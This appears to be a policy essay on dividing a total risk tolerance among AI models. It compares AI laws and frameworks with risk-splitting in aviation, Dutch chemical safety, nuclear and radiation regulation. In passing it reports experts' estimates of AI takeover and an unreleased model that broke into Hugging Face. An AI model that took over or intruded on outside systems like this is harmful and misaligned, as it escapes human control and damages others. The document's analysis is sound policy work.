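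New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties from the start of 2027. It is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Incident reports and audits could supply some of the information needed to estimate total risk, but these laws apply to each company separately.

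Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

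A regulator that can block models could in principle refuse one because earlier models had already used up the total risk allowed, but only if a law set that total or told someone to set it. The main provisions of the three proposals instead concern whether a particular model is dangerous, how a company behaves or how quickly capabilities advance.

| Instrument | Main limit or duty | Unit of account | Risks added together |
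|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Safeguards at capability thresholds; risk reports | Model for thresholds, company for reports | The company's own models and threats, mostly in words |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards at High and Critical capability | Model, by domain | No stated total |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Safeguards at critical capability levels | Model, by domain | No stated total |
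| EU Code of Practice | Acceptance criteria that the developer writes | Model | All systemic risks of one model |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Developer; harm per incident | No stated total |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a framework; report incidents | Developer | No stated total |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | Developer | No stated total |
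| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Evaluations; power to block dangerous models | Model | None among the main provisions |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release | Model | None among the main provisions |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators in companies; liability; possible limits on capability growth | Company and model | None among the main provisions |

### A common ceiling is not a limit on the total

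On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

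Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which tends to go with greater ability. The measure would give companies a common scale for reporting.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

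Even with a better measure, the proposal would not limit total risk, because any number of models could reach the ceiling without anyone breaking the agreement. Perplexity scores also can't be added together to measure the joint danger of two models.

A ceiling could still greatly reduce the total. In the earlier example with 40 models, the five most dangerous accounted for over 90% of the risk, so halving the risk from those five alone would cut the yearly total from about 0.53% to 0.28%. A common ceiling would also make companies' decisions easier to compare. Ziosi and colleagues consider the difficulty of comparing them a weakness of today's frameworks.

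Rules on the speed of progress also don't limit the total risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include speed limits meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with broader measures to pace development. He wants to give developers and governments more time to manage the risks. Slower progress may well make each new model safer, but the total can still rise as more models come into use.

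### The case for judging one model at a time

Rules for single models are easier to enforce than a limit on total risk. A regulator can test a model and refuse permission to release it if the result exceeds a published threshold. If the law limited only the total, and five companies together exceeded it, the regulator would have to decide which of them had broken the rule, and the last to release a model might have added the least risk.

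A developer also controls most of what a per-model test examines. It can train the model differently, restrict who uses it or delay its release, but it cannot make a competitor do the same and may not know what the competitor is about to release. Under a fixed threshold, it can plan safeguards months ahead because another company's product won't change the requirement.

Finally, nobody has to track the combined risk across companies. Companies need not agree on how to convert cyber and biological risks into one unit, or share estimates that could reveal security weaknesses. This matters because most frameworks still lack a measurable tolerance of their own. Waiting for a reliable total before limiting any model could leave obvious dangers unchecked.

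OpenAI's experience in August shows that such rules are useful but depend on good estimates. Constantin reported that the company paused work on Astra after finding that it might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI also required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, another of its models, even though this added about 20% to the computing required. Neither step required calculating total risk. But the company had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

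A regulator could limit total risk and keep tests for single models by working out from the total how strict each test must be. A developer would still face a threshold for its own model, but that threshold would be somewhat less predictable because it would have to tighten as other companies released more models. The regulator would also need comparable risk estimates from every company, and so would have to keep a shared account of risk, which per-model rules do not require.

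## How have other industries divided one limit among many sources of risk?

Regulators have divided risk limits most explicitly in aviation, Dutch chemical safety and radiation protection. American nuclear regulators considered a limit for each site but chose one for each reactor. The arithmetic is simple in every case, but the result depends heavily on how many sources there are, whether they can fail together and what counts as one source.

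### One in a billion flight-hours

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours began as a share of a larger figure. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises aircraft makers on how to comply with the rule, traces it to British regulators' work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. They started with all severe accidents and worked down to a single failure condition, meaning one way in which an aircraft's systems can fail:

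1. They put the rate of severe accidents from all causes at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the aircraft's systems, so systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight-hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic. An equal split gave each of them one per billion flight-hours.

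The regulators chose an equal split for practical reasons. The Concorde standard required the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to stay below one in ten million per flight-hour. During certification, the regulators found that analysing every hazard to prove this was "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". With a fixed share for each condition, nobody had to calculate the sum, but the total then depended on the assumed number of conditions, which was 100. An aircraft with 200 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have twice the intended total, and no test of a single condition would reveal it.

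The FAA still uses the Concorde figures, but it states that they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Engineers may use them only to evaluate hazards that statistics can describe, and must combine them with judgement. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen. The guidance also rules out any design in which a single fault could foreseeably cause a catastrophe, however improbable the fault. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft built under this combination of rules have been acceptably safe in service.

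The limit is a rate, so the yearly number of accidents still depends on how many hours aircraft fly. If system failures caused severe accidents at the full permitted rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have about five such accidents each year.

Engineers add up the probabilities of the different faults that could cause a single failure condition. The FAA guidance gives an example in which seven combinations of faults could each cause the same catastrophic condition on a flight of two and a half hours. Their probabilities add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight-hour, just within the limit. But three of the combinations break separate rules about hidden faults, which can go unnoticed for more than one flight. One includes a hidden fault with a probability of 4 in 1,000, when the maximum is 1 in 1,000. The designer therefore has to change the system even though the total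 is acceptable.

All these sums assume that faults are independent. Because that may be false, the guidance recommends separate studies of equipment installed close together, of outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and of design or maintenance errors that could affect several components at once.

### From a Dutch national limit to a single plant

Dutch engineers started with deaths in the whole country. The national criterion of the Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, as TU Delft presents it, is:

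E + k·σ ≤ 100·β

E is the expected number of deaths per year from an activity, such as running chemical plants. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the yearly toll varies around that average. The factor k, which the committee set at 3, determines how much this variation counts. The policy factor β makes the limit looser for risks people choose and stricter for risks others impose on them.

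The standard deviation makes rare, large accidents count for more. The two accidents compared earlier, a 1 in 100 yearly chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100, have the same E but different standard deviations. For a single possible accident with probability p and n deaths, σ² = p(1 − p)n², which gives a standard deviation of 0.0995 for the small accident and 1.000 for the large one. (TU Delft prints 0.0099 and 0.995, and its formula omits the square on the number of deaths.) With k at 3, the left side of the criterion is about 0.31 for the small accident and 3.01 for the large one, so the large accident counts as almost ten times worse.

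The committee's engineers derived β from statistics on how people die. They set it at 100 for mountain climbing, 10 for motorcycling, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for a nearby factory. This approach assumes that the risks people now live with show what they find acceptable. In *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) calls the assumption controversial but useful for spotting unusually dangerous activities. He also doubts that β should depend on how voluntary an activity is, since a poor man may accept the risk of driving an unsafe car to work because he has no alternative. Jongejan would rather base β on the benefits of an activity, the cost of making it safer and the available substitutes.

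To get from the national criterion to a limit for one site, suppose that N sites each have a yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The derivation takes four steps:

1. For one site, σ² is p(1 − p)n², which is almost exactly p·n² when p is small.
2. For independent sites these values add up, so the national σ² is N·p·n² and the national σ is n·√(N·p).
3. If E is small enough to ignore, the national criterion becomes k·n·√(N·p) ≤ 100·β.
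4. Solving for p gives p ≤ C / n², where C = (100·β / (k·√N))².

This is a limit line with a steepness of 2, which follows from using the standard deviation, so the engineers did not have to choose it separately. With β at 0.03, k at 3 and 1,000 sites, C is (3 / 94.9)², or 0.001, the value used in the Dutch line for hazardous installations.

The match shows that the site limit and the national criterion can be consistent, but not that either is right. The β of 0.03 is three times the value TU Delft lists for a factory. With the listed value of 0.01, C would be about 0.00011, and every site's limit would be nine times stricter.

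Ignoring E makes little difference for large accidents. If all 1,000 sites are at the limit and each could have an accident that kills ten people, E is 0.1 and 3σ is 3, so the total exceeds the national limit of 3 by about 3%. For accidents that kill one person, it exceeds the limit by about a third.

The assumption that sites fail independently matters far more. If one cause made all 1,000 sites fail together, the national σ would be about 32 times as large. To meet the same national criterion, C would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million. The derivation also assumes that each site can have only one size of accident. A site whose F-N curve touched the line at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths would use about three times its intended share of σ².

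For floods, the same formula gives a limit about 110 times looser than for chemical plants. The Netherlands has about 100 dike rings, which are areas enclosed by flood defences and high ground. With β at 0.1, C is 0.11. A factor of ten comes from having a tenth as many sources share the total, and a further factor of 11 comes from the larger β. But a single storm can threaten several dike rings at once, so the assumption of independence is harder to defend here.

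The derivation does not require equal shares. Ignoring the small contribution of E, the national criterion for chemical plants is met whenever the constants of all the sites sum to 1 or less. A government could give one site 0.002 if it took the extra 0.001 from others, and Jongejan argues that shares should differ.

In practice, Dutch authorities could let a site exceed the line if they had good reasons. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 review, *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, describes the line as a target with which authorities had to compare each site's societal risk, but the individual risk limit of one in a million a year for homes, schools and hospitals was binding. According to TU Delft, authorities must justify a decision to exceed the line or to accept a risk below it.

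French assessors add up the risks of accidents at a plant without precise probabilities. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, they sort possible accidents into frequency classes that differ by a factor of ten, so ten accidents in class E, the rarest, count as one in class D. The "low" and "very low" ratings in AI companies' risk reports could be added in a similar way if the companies agreed what frequency each rating stood for.

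### When the unit of account changes the verdict

The Dutch formula treats every site as one source, but for other activities it is less obvious what to count as one source. The Dutch limit line for transporting hazardous materials applied to each kilometre of a route, with a C of 0.01. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. On the even route, every kilometre is exactly at the limit. On the uneven route, one kilometre exceeds the limit by a factor of five and the risk on the other 24 is low.

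When each kilometre is tested separately, the even route passes and the uneven one fails, even though the even route uses 25 kilometres' worth of allowance and the uneven route little more than five. A limit of ten kilometres' worth for the whole route would reverse both results. People who live beside the dangerous kilometre would still need protection, which a limit on individual risk can provide.

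The same choice arises for the national total. Jongejan notes that a government could set one limit for all hazardous materials on all forms of transport, or separate limits for each material, each form of transport or each combination. He chose a limit for all materials on one form of transport, such as road, because he assumed that this was closest to what worries the public. If a government instead set a separate limit for each material, it would have to decide whether the sum of those limits was acceptable.

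Company boundaries can also change the result. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Jongejan, Evans and Verlander (1997) showed that moving flights between two airlines could change whether their risks were judged acceptable. In a hypothetical example, each airline may have at most 0.1 accidents a year that kill ten or more people and at most 0.01 that kill 100 or more. Every small-aircraft crash kills ten people, and every large-aircraft crash kills 100. Two airlines start with identical mixed fleets, then exchange aircraft so that one flies only small aircraft and the other only large ones. The airline with the large aircraft could then exceed the limit for accidents that kill 100 or more, even though the two airlines' combined risk has not changed.

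| Airline | Accidents per year with 10 or more deaths (limit 0.1) | Accidents per year with 100 or more deaths (limit 0.01) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each airline with a mixed fleet | 0.099 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Small aircraft only | 0.18 | 0 | Fail |
| Large aircraft only | 0.018 | 0.018 | Fail |

Both airlines pass before the exchange and fail after it, even though the same aircraft make the same flights and the airlines' combined expected deaths stay at 3.6 a year.

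Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, trace the problem to the fact that the test depends only on the point where the F-N curve is highest relative to the limit line. In their example, two systems are each exactly at the limit, one with ten-death accidents and the other with 100-death accidents. Judged as one system against a limit twice as high, they reach only 55% of it, whereas a consistent rule would put the combined system exactly at its limit.

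Evans and Verlander recommend judging risks by the average harm they cause. Averages can be added, so the total stays the same however the activities are divided among owners. A regulator can still treat a hundred deaths at once differently from a hundred separate deaths. Jongejan describes a measure that multiplies the frequency of each accident by the number of deaths raised to a chosen power. With a power of 2, one accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 100 accidents with ten deaths each. The two airlines then have the same combined score before and after they exchange aircraft. A risk budget in such a unit can be divided and added up again without changing its size.

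However, a better unit does not help if each new company receives its own full allowance. Suppose a chemical plant has a yearly chance of 4 in 100,000 of an accident that kills ten people, four times what the Dutch line allows. If its owner divides it into four legally separate companies with equal risks, each has a chance of 1 in 100,000 and meets the limit, but the total risk to the neighbours is unchanged.

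Dutch rules once blocked this manoeuvre. Jongejan explains that the new companies would have been neighbours, and the danger they posed to each other would almost certainly have exceeded the limit on individual risk, so one of them would have had to close. The government dropped this provision on neighbouring plants when it introduced a new safety decree in 2004.

A different kind of rule in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, could also discourage owners from splitting a plant. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reports that Flemish assessments of societal risk left out a plant's own workers but included people at neighbouring plants. If an owner split a plant in two, the assessment of each half would have to include the other half's workers.

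### Reactors that share a site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to choose between limiting the risk from each reactor and limiting the risk from each site. Under one of its safety goals, nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the usual figure for this limit as 5 in 10 million per year for a person living within about a mile of the plant's boundary.

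The NRC originally proposed to apply its numerical goals to whole sites. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk*, some commenters objected that this would set stricter requirements for reactors that shared a site than for those that stood alone. The Commission did not want to disfavour sites with several reactors, so in the early 1980s it applied the goals to each reactor instead. Around 2013, the United States had 32 sites with two operating reactors and three sites with three. Three reactors that each just met the goal would together expose a neighbour to a yearly risk of death of 1.5 in a million, or 0.3% of the ordinary risk of accidental death.

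A reasonable argument for the NRC's choice is that three reactors in similar surroundings cause about the same number of expected deaths nationally whether they stand on one site or three. A limit per site would favour an owner who spread them out. But people who live near all three reactors bear three times the risk of people near only one, and a single earthquake or flood can damage all three. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to accidents at several reactors on one site at Fukushima, Japan.

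The choice of unit also affected what analysts studied. The NRC acknowledges that, because its goals applied to single reactors, it had no regulatory reason to estimate a site's total risk. In 1983 the Commission told its staff to stop considering the effects of severe accidents at sites with several reactors, work it believed had "minimal value for improved safety". *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2011) criticized most of the risk assessments behind regulatory decisions for largely ignoring accidents involving several reactors. It also argued for a somewhat different reading of the NRC's safety goals.

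Another NRC rule, on how far reactors must be from towns, does take dependence into account. If an accident in one reactor could not start an accident in another, the owner may calculate the distances for each reactor separately. If the reactors are so connected that an accident in one could affect the safety of another, the owner must assume that all the connected reactors release radioactive material at the same time. Because the rule addresses accidents that spread from reactor to reactor, two unconnected reactors could pass as independent even if the same earthquake would damage both.

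Countries differ on whether they apply nuclear risk limits to each reactor or to the whole site. Gordon and colleagues report that South Korea calculates the risk of death for each reactor. Britain calculates both this risk and the risk of an accident that kills 100 people for the whole site, so a new reactor has to be assessed together with the existing ones. The upper British target for such accidents is 1 in 100,000 per year and the lower one is 1 in 10 million. However, Britain sets its targets for radiation doses from accidents separately for each facility. Most countries have set their goals for single reactors, and Gordon and colleagues describe goals for whole sites as an emerging issue.

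In March 2026, the NRC moved partway towards using a unit larger than a single reactor. Its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), an optional set of licensing rules, defines a plant as one or more reactors with their supporting facilities. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) explains that designers start from safety criteria for the plant and work down to the functions and equipment needed to meet them. Mondaq's legal commentary *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* adds that risk assessments should cover the combined effects of several reactor modules, which matters for designs that place many small reactors side by side.

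The larger unit does not amount to a fixed limit for each site. The NRC rules allow one site to hold several plants. They also do not write the NRC's numerical health goals into law, according to *Part 53* by the Breakthrough Institute, an energy and technology research organisation, so applicants must define their own measures of risk. The institute expects most applicants to use the established figures.

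Nuclear regulators also divide risk within a plant and over time. Gordon and colleagues list a Canadian criterion under which a failure to shut down the reactor may cause a large radioactive release at most once in 10 million years of operation. That is a tenth of the Canadian objective for large releases from all causes at a new plant. Under Czech criteria, a modification to a reactor may add less than 5 in a million to the yearly probability of core damage. The overall probability of damage to nuclear fuel may not exceed 1 in 10,000, which limits how far successive small increases can add up. Hungary does not allow modifications to increase risk.

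### Radiation doses from several sources

Radiation protection starts from a limit for each person and then restricts the sources that can expose that person. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most national rules follow, advises that a member of the public should receive no more than 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) a year from regulated activities. The limit excludes medical treatment and ordinary natural background radiation.

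The operator of a factory or power station cannot easily know what dose people nearby receive from other sources. The Commission therefore recommends a lower ceiling for each source, called a dose constraint, which designers and regulators use when planning it. Operators must then reduce doses as far below the constraint as is reasonably achievable. In England and Wales, regulators of radioactive discharges apply a maximum of 0.3 millisieverts a year from a new source and 0.5 from a whole site.

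Together, the two maximums limit the dose from sources that share a site. Two new sources on one site could not both use their full allowance of 0.3 millisieverts, because a neighbour would then receive 0.6, which is above the site maximum of 0.5. A person living between two sites could receive 0.5 from each and would just reach the overall limit of 1. A third site nearby could push the dose over that limit, so the regulator still has to check the total for the people most exposed.

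These shares are much larger than an equal division among all the country's sources would allow. They can be large because a person usually receives significant doses from only a few nearby sources. The regulator can estimate the total dose to the most exposed people and tighten individual permits if it is too high. But if each source could cause a catastrophe that reached everyone, every source would count towards every person's total, and the shares would have to shrink as the number of sources grew.

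### The conditions that made division possible

In these industries, regulators know which sources they are dividing the risk among, or can at least say how many there are. Aircraft makers list the ways their systems can fail before they calculate any probabilities. Reactors and significant radioactive discharges need licences. The Dutch formula makes the limit stricter as the number of sites grows, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 sites would halve C. An unlicensed plant would add risk that nobody had counted, even if every licensed plant met its limit.

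The regulators also have authority over all the sources that share a limit. The Dutch government can apply one limit to every chemical plant in the country, so an operator cannot avoid it by moving to another Dutch town. Aviation crosses borders, but the FAA and its European counterpart have agreed on the same classes of failure and probabilities for them. Without such an agreement, a manufacturer could seek approval wherever the limits were loosest. American satellite regulators have no such authority over foreign launches.

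Finally, regulators could compare their figures with experience. The British regulators of Concorde began with an estimated accident rate and a rough breakdown of causes. Dutch engineers used death statistics to set β, and Jongejan could draw a national F-N curve for the transport of hazardous materials by road. Severe reactor accidents are rare, so nuclear regulators have had much less data and rely on models that combine the probabilities of smaller failures. Those models can miss risks that their builders leave out, as happened with accidents involving several reactors.

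Regulators can also use experience to correct a poor division. The assumption of 100 failure conditions was a guess, and the FAA cites the safety record of aircraft in service to justify keeping the resulting limit. If the guess had been badly wrong, accident investigators would probably have found out from crashes that killed at most a few hundred people each. A regulator dividing a tolerance for events that could kill millions cannot wait to learn from accidents that the shares were too large.

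## How large could the total for AI be, and who may set it?

There is no agreed way to choose the total. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) say the process by which society should choose it is "undetermined". They suggest starting with surveys, or with the risks people already accept. A government could also copy a limit from another industry, or weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers. These methods can give totals that differ by a factor of millions.

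### Copying a limit

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell reasons that if a one in ten million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". These figures imply a present risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

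Russell's starting point and his margin are both open to question. Some official reactor limits are much looser than the one he starts from. The Czech limit on damage to nuclear fuel, for example, is 1 in 10,000 a year. Making it 10 to 100 times stricter, as Russell does with his, would give between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. His margin is also a judgement. Extinction would kill eight million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 1,000, so even a risk-neutral limit line would require a far larger margin.

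The aviation limit is harder to copy because a regulator would have to decide what counts as an hour of AI operation. The limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one per 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. If an hour of AI operation meant one copy of a model running for an hour, 10,000 copies running continuously could cause a catastrophe about every 11 years and still meet the limit.

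The Dutch national criterion, E + k·σ ≤ 100·β, takes the number of deaths into account. Suppose that AI could cause only one kind of catastrophe, which would kill a million people and has a yearly probability p. With k at 3 and β at 0.1, the value for flooding, the calculation is:

1. The right side is 100 × 0.1 = 10.
2. The expected toll E is 1,000,000 × p, and the standard deviation σ is almost exactly 1,000,000 × √p.
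3. When p is tiny, E is negligible, which leaves 3,000,000 × √p ≤ 10.
4. So p can be at most (10 / 3,000,000)², or about 1 in 90 billion.

The limit is proportional to the square of β, so it would be 1 in 9 trillion with the value for a nearby factory (0.01) and 1 in 900 million with the value for driving (1).

Dutch engineers made this criterion for one small country and for much smaller accidents. A million deaths would be more than 5% of the Dutch population but only about 0.01% of the world's. If a regulator raised the permitted toll in proportion to population, from 10 to about 4,400, the limit would be about 1 in 460,000 a year, roughly 200,000 times looser than the unscaled limit. The criterion gives no reason to prefer either version.

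### Inferring a limit from what people accept

Dutch engineers inferred their values of β in this way. The reasoning, as Jongejan explains it, is that accident statistics may reflect a long process of trial and error that has struck a reasonable balance between safety and other interests. AI has had no such process, and using AI does not show that someone accepts the risk of catastrophe, because giving it up would not make that person noticeably safer.

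Political priorities are an equally poor guide to how much risk people tolerate. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. Although 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. This doesn't show that the rest of the 27% tolerate a likely extinction, because they may doubt that politicians can prevent it or may not have meant their first answer literally.

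### Weighing costs against benefits

American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it. For comparison, the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

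The same valuation can also be used to calculate a tolerance from AI's benefits. If AI brought each American benefits worth $1,000 a year, they would balance a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of everyone in the country dying. This calculation leaves out future generations and treats the loss of a whole population as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

Larger benefits would justify larger risks, but how much larger depends on how much people who are already well off value extra wealth. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, standard economic analysis implies that society should accept a one-off extinction risk of about one in three in return for very fast growth. If extra consumption loses its value more quickly, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, but it rises to around 25% if AI also halves death rates. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who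 assumes that extra consumption loses its value more quickly would either choose not to build transformative AI or give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk.

Jongejan warns that cost-benefit analysis is unlikely to help much when people disagree about value judgements, such as how much weight to give the future. The benefits of AI are also hard to measure. Caputo and colleagues point out, for example, that no one can easily predict how much a particular system will help cure cancer. They recommend focusing on harm until risks and benefits can be compared properly.

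The table compares the yearly limits from these calculations.

| Basis | Catastrophe | Highest acceptable yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits worth $1,000 per person a year | Death of a whole population | 1 in 10,000 |
| Czech reactor limit with Russell's margin | Extinction | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| Dutch criterion, scaled to world population | One million deaths | 1 in 460,000 |
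| Russell's own figures | Extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| Dutch criterion, unscaled | One million deaths | 1 in 90 billion |

### Asking the public

Recent polls show widespread concern about AI, but their main results do not include the probability of catastrophe that people would accept. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who gave all these answers might accept a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a one in a thousand chance, or none.

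Poll questions about proof of safety come closer to measuring the public's tolerance for risk. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, lists two such polls. In an American one, 64% wanted either no superhuman AI at all or none until it was proved safe and controllable. In a British one, 83% said governments should make companies prove that their models are safe before releasing them. Taken literally, these answers imply a tolerance of zero, but Jongejan notes that nobody can know an activity to be perfectly safe, and that refusing every risk leads to absurdity. The Dutch, for example, would have to move millions of people to higher ground, where they might face other dangers.

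A survey meant to set the total would therefore have to ask people how much proof is enough. It could offer them pairs of options, each with a stated yearly risk and stated benefits. The questions would be hard to word, because few people intuitively grasp the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

Published proposals for AI rarely state an acceptable probability either, though Russell's does. The framework by Campos and colleagues includes a 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure, but only to illustrate how to write a tolerance.

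### If the risk already exceeds the total

Some prominent researchers put the present risk far above every limit in the table. One of them, Paul Christiano, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems would be in charge and people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

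Christiano, an OpenAI board member, put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He saw a higher chance, "maybe" 20%, of a broader event in which misaligned AI would, within a year, leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). He thought the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

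Other estimates cover longer periods. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

A 10% chance in one year is ten million times Russell's looser limit and nine billion times the unscaled Dutch one. Even if Christiano's estimate were 500 times too high, the risk would still be twice the loosest limit in the table. A takeover is not the same event as extinction or a million deaths, and the reliability of such estimates is a separate problem. But to show that AI met Russell's looser limit, a sceptic would have to argue that the yearly risk was below one in 100 million, not just that it was small. Only the most permissive economic assumptions, which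 allow a risk of up to one in three, would allow a 10% chance.

If the existing risk exceeds the total, a regulator has nothing to share out and can only assign reductions. Suppose, with invented figures, that society tolerates a yearly chance of catastrophe of 100 per million and that three developers impose risks of 500, 300 and 200 per million. Together they must remove 900 per million. A fourth company could not add any risk unless the others made even larger cuts.

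The speed of the reductions also matters. If the risk started at 10% a year and halved annually, it would take 24 years to fall below one in 100 million, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way would be about 19%. If it fell tenfold each year, it would take seven years and the chance would be about 11%, nearly all of it in the first year. Choosing gradual cuts therefore means accepting most of the danger at the start. Caputo and colleagues hold that systems whose risk exceeds society's tolerance should stay out of use unless safeguards can reliably contain it, so the assigned reduction could require withdrawing some models.

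A government might instead raise the total to a level that companies could meet. The total would then be based on what companies could achieve rather than on how much risk society had decided to accept.

### Who should decide

Like Campos and colleagues, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits. They add that regulators can consult the public, as the NRC did for its nuclear safety goals. Caputo and colleagues also want public deliberation and governments to settle how much risk is acceptable, because society bears the combined risk from all companies. Russell told NDTV at a 2026 AI summit in Delhi that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

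Experts can inform this decision but have no special authority to make it. Jongejan argues that no scientist can claim superior knowledge of which risks everyone should accept. Consulting a range of organisations does not provide a public mandate either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on two workshops with people from universities, industry, civil society and government, but the participants did not necessarily endorse its recommendations.

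The argument for letting developers set limits in the meantime is that they already do. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance, though outsiders usually cannot tell what it is. They want developers that publish a figure to also consult the public and justify any large departure from other industries' norms. For example, a company that accepted even a 1% yearly chance of extinction would have to justify a limit a million times higher than Russell's.

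Competition makes it hard for a developer to choose a strict limit. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. He adds in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would stop only if everyone else agreed to stop. The tolerance a company announces may therefore depend more on its rivals than on what its leaders consider safe.

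A single government faces a similar problem, because a catastrophe could cross its borders. If ten countries each allowed their developers a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe, everyone in the world would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the AI race would require coordination among all relevant companies and governments. A shared limit on risk would need similarly wide participation. Countries would also have to agree on how to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, though a country with poor hospitals might accept more risk than a rich one in return for better medicine.

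### Can anyone consent for everyone?

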